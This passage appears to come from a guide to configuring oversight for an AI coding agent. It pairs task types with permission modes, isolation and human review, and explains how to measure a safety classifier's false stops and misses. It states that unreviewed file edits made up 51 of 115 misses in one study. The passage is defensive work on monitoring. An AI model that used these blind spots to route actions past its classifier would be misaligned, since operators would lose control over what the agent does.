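| Writing and testing code in a project with backups | Auto mode | False stops cost little, and people miss more dangers |
| Tidying up shared branches, jobs or storage | Auto mode, with exact targets in the request and edits to state files blocked | The classifier can't look up ownership |
| Running unfamiliar packages or scripts | An isolated environment without passwords or private data | The command doesn't reveal the harm |
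| Changing live systems | Careful human review, plus rules that always block the worst commands | B is very large, and such changes are few enough to read properly |

For work that only touches disposable files, bypass mode in an isolated environment may be enough, because B is close to zero.

The owner should then replace the published error rates with local ones. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions, and labelling those gives the precision. Estimating the misses requires a sample of the actions that ran, including file edits. A sample of only the classifier's decisions would omit these edits, which accounted for 51 of the 115 misses Ji and colleagues found.
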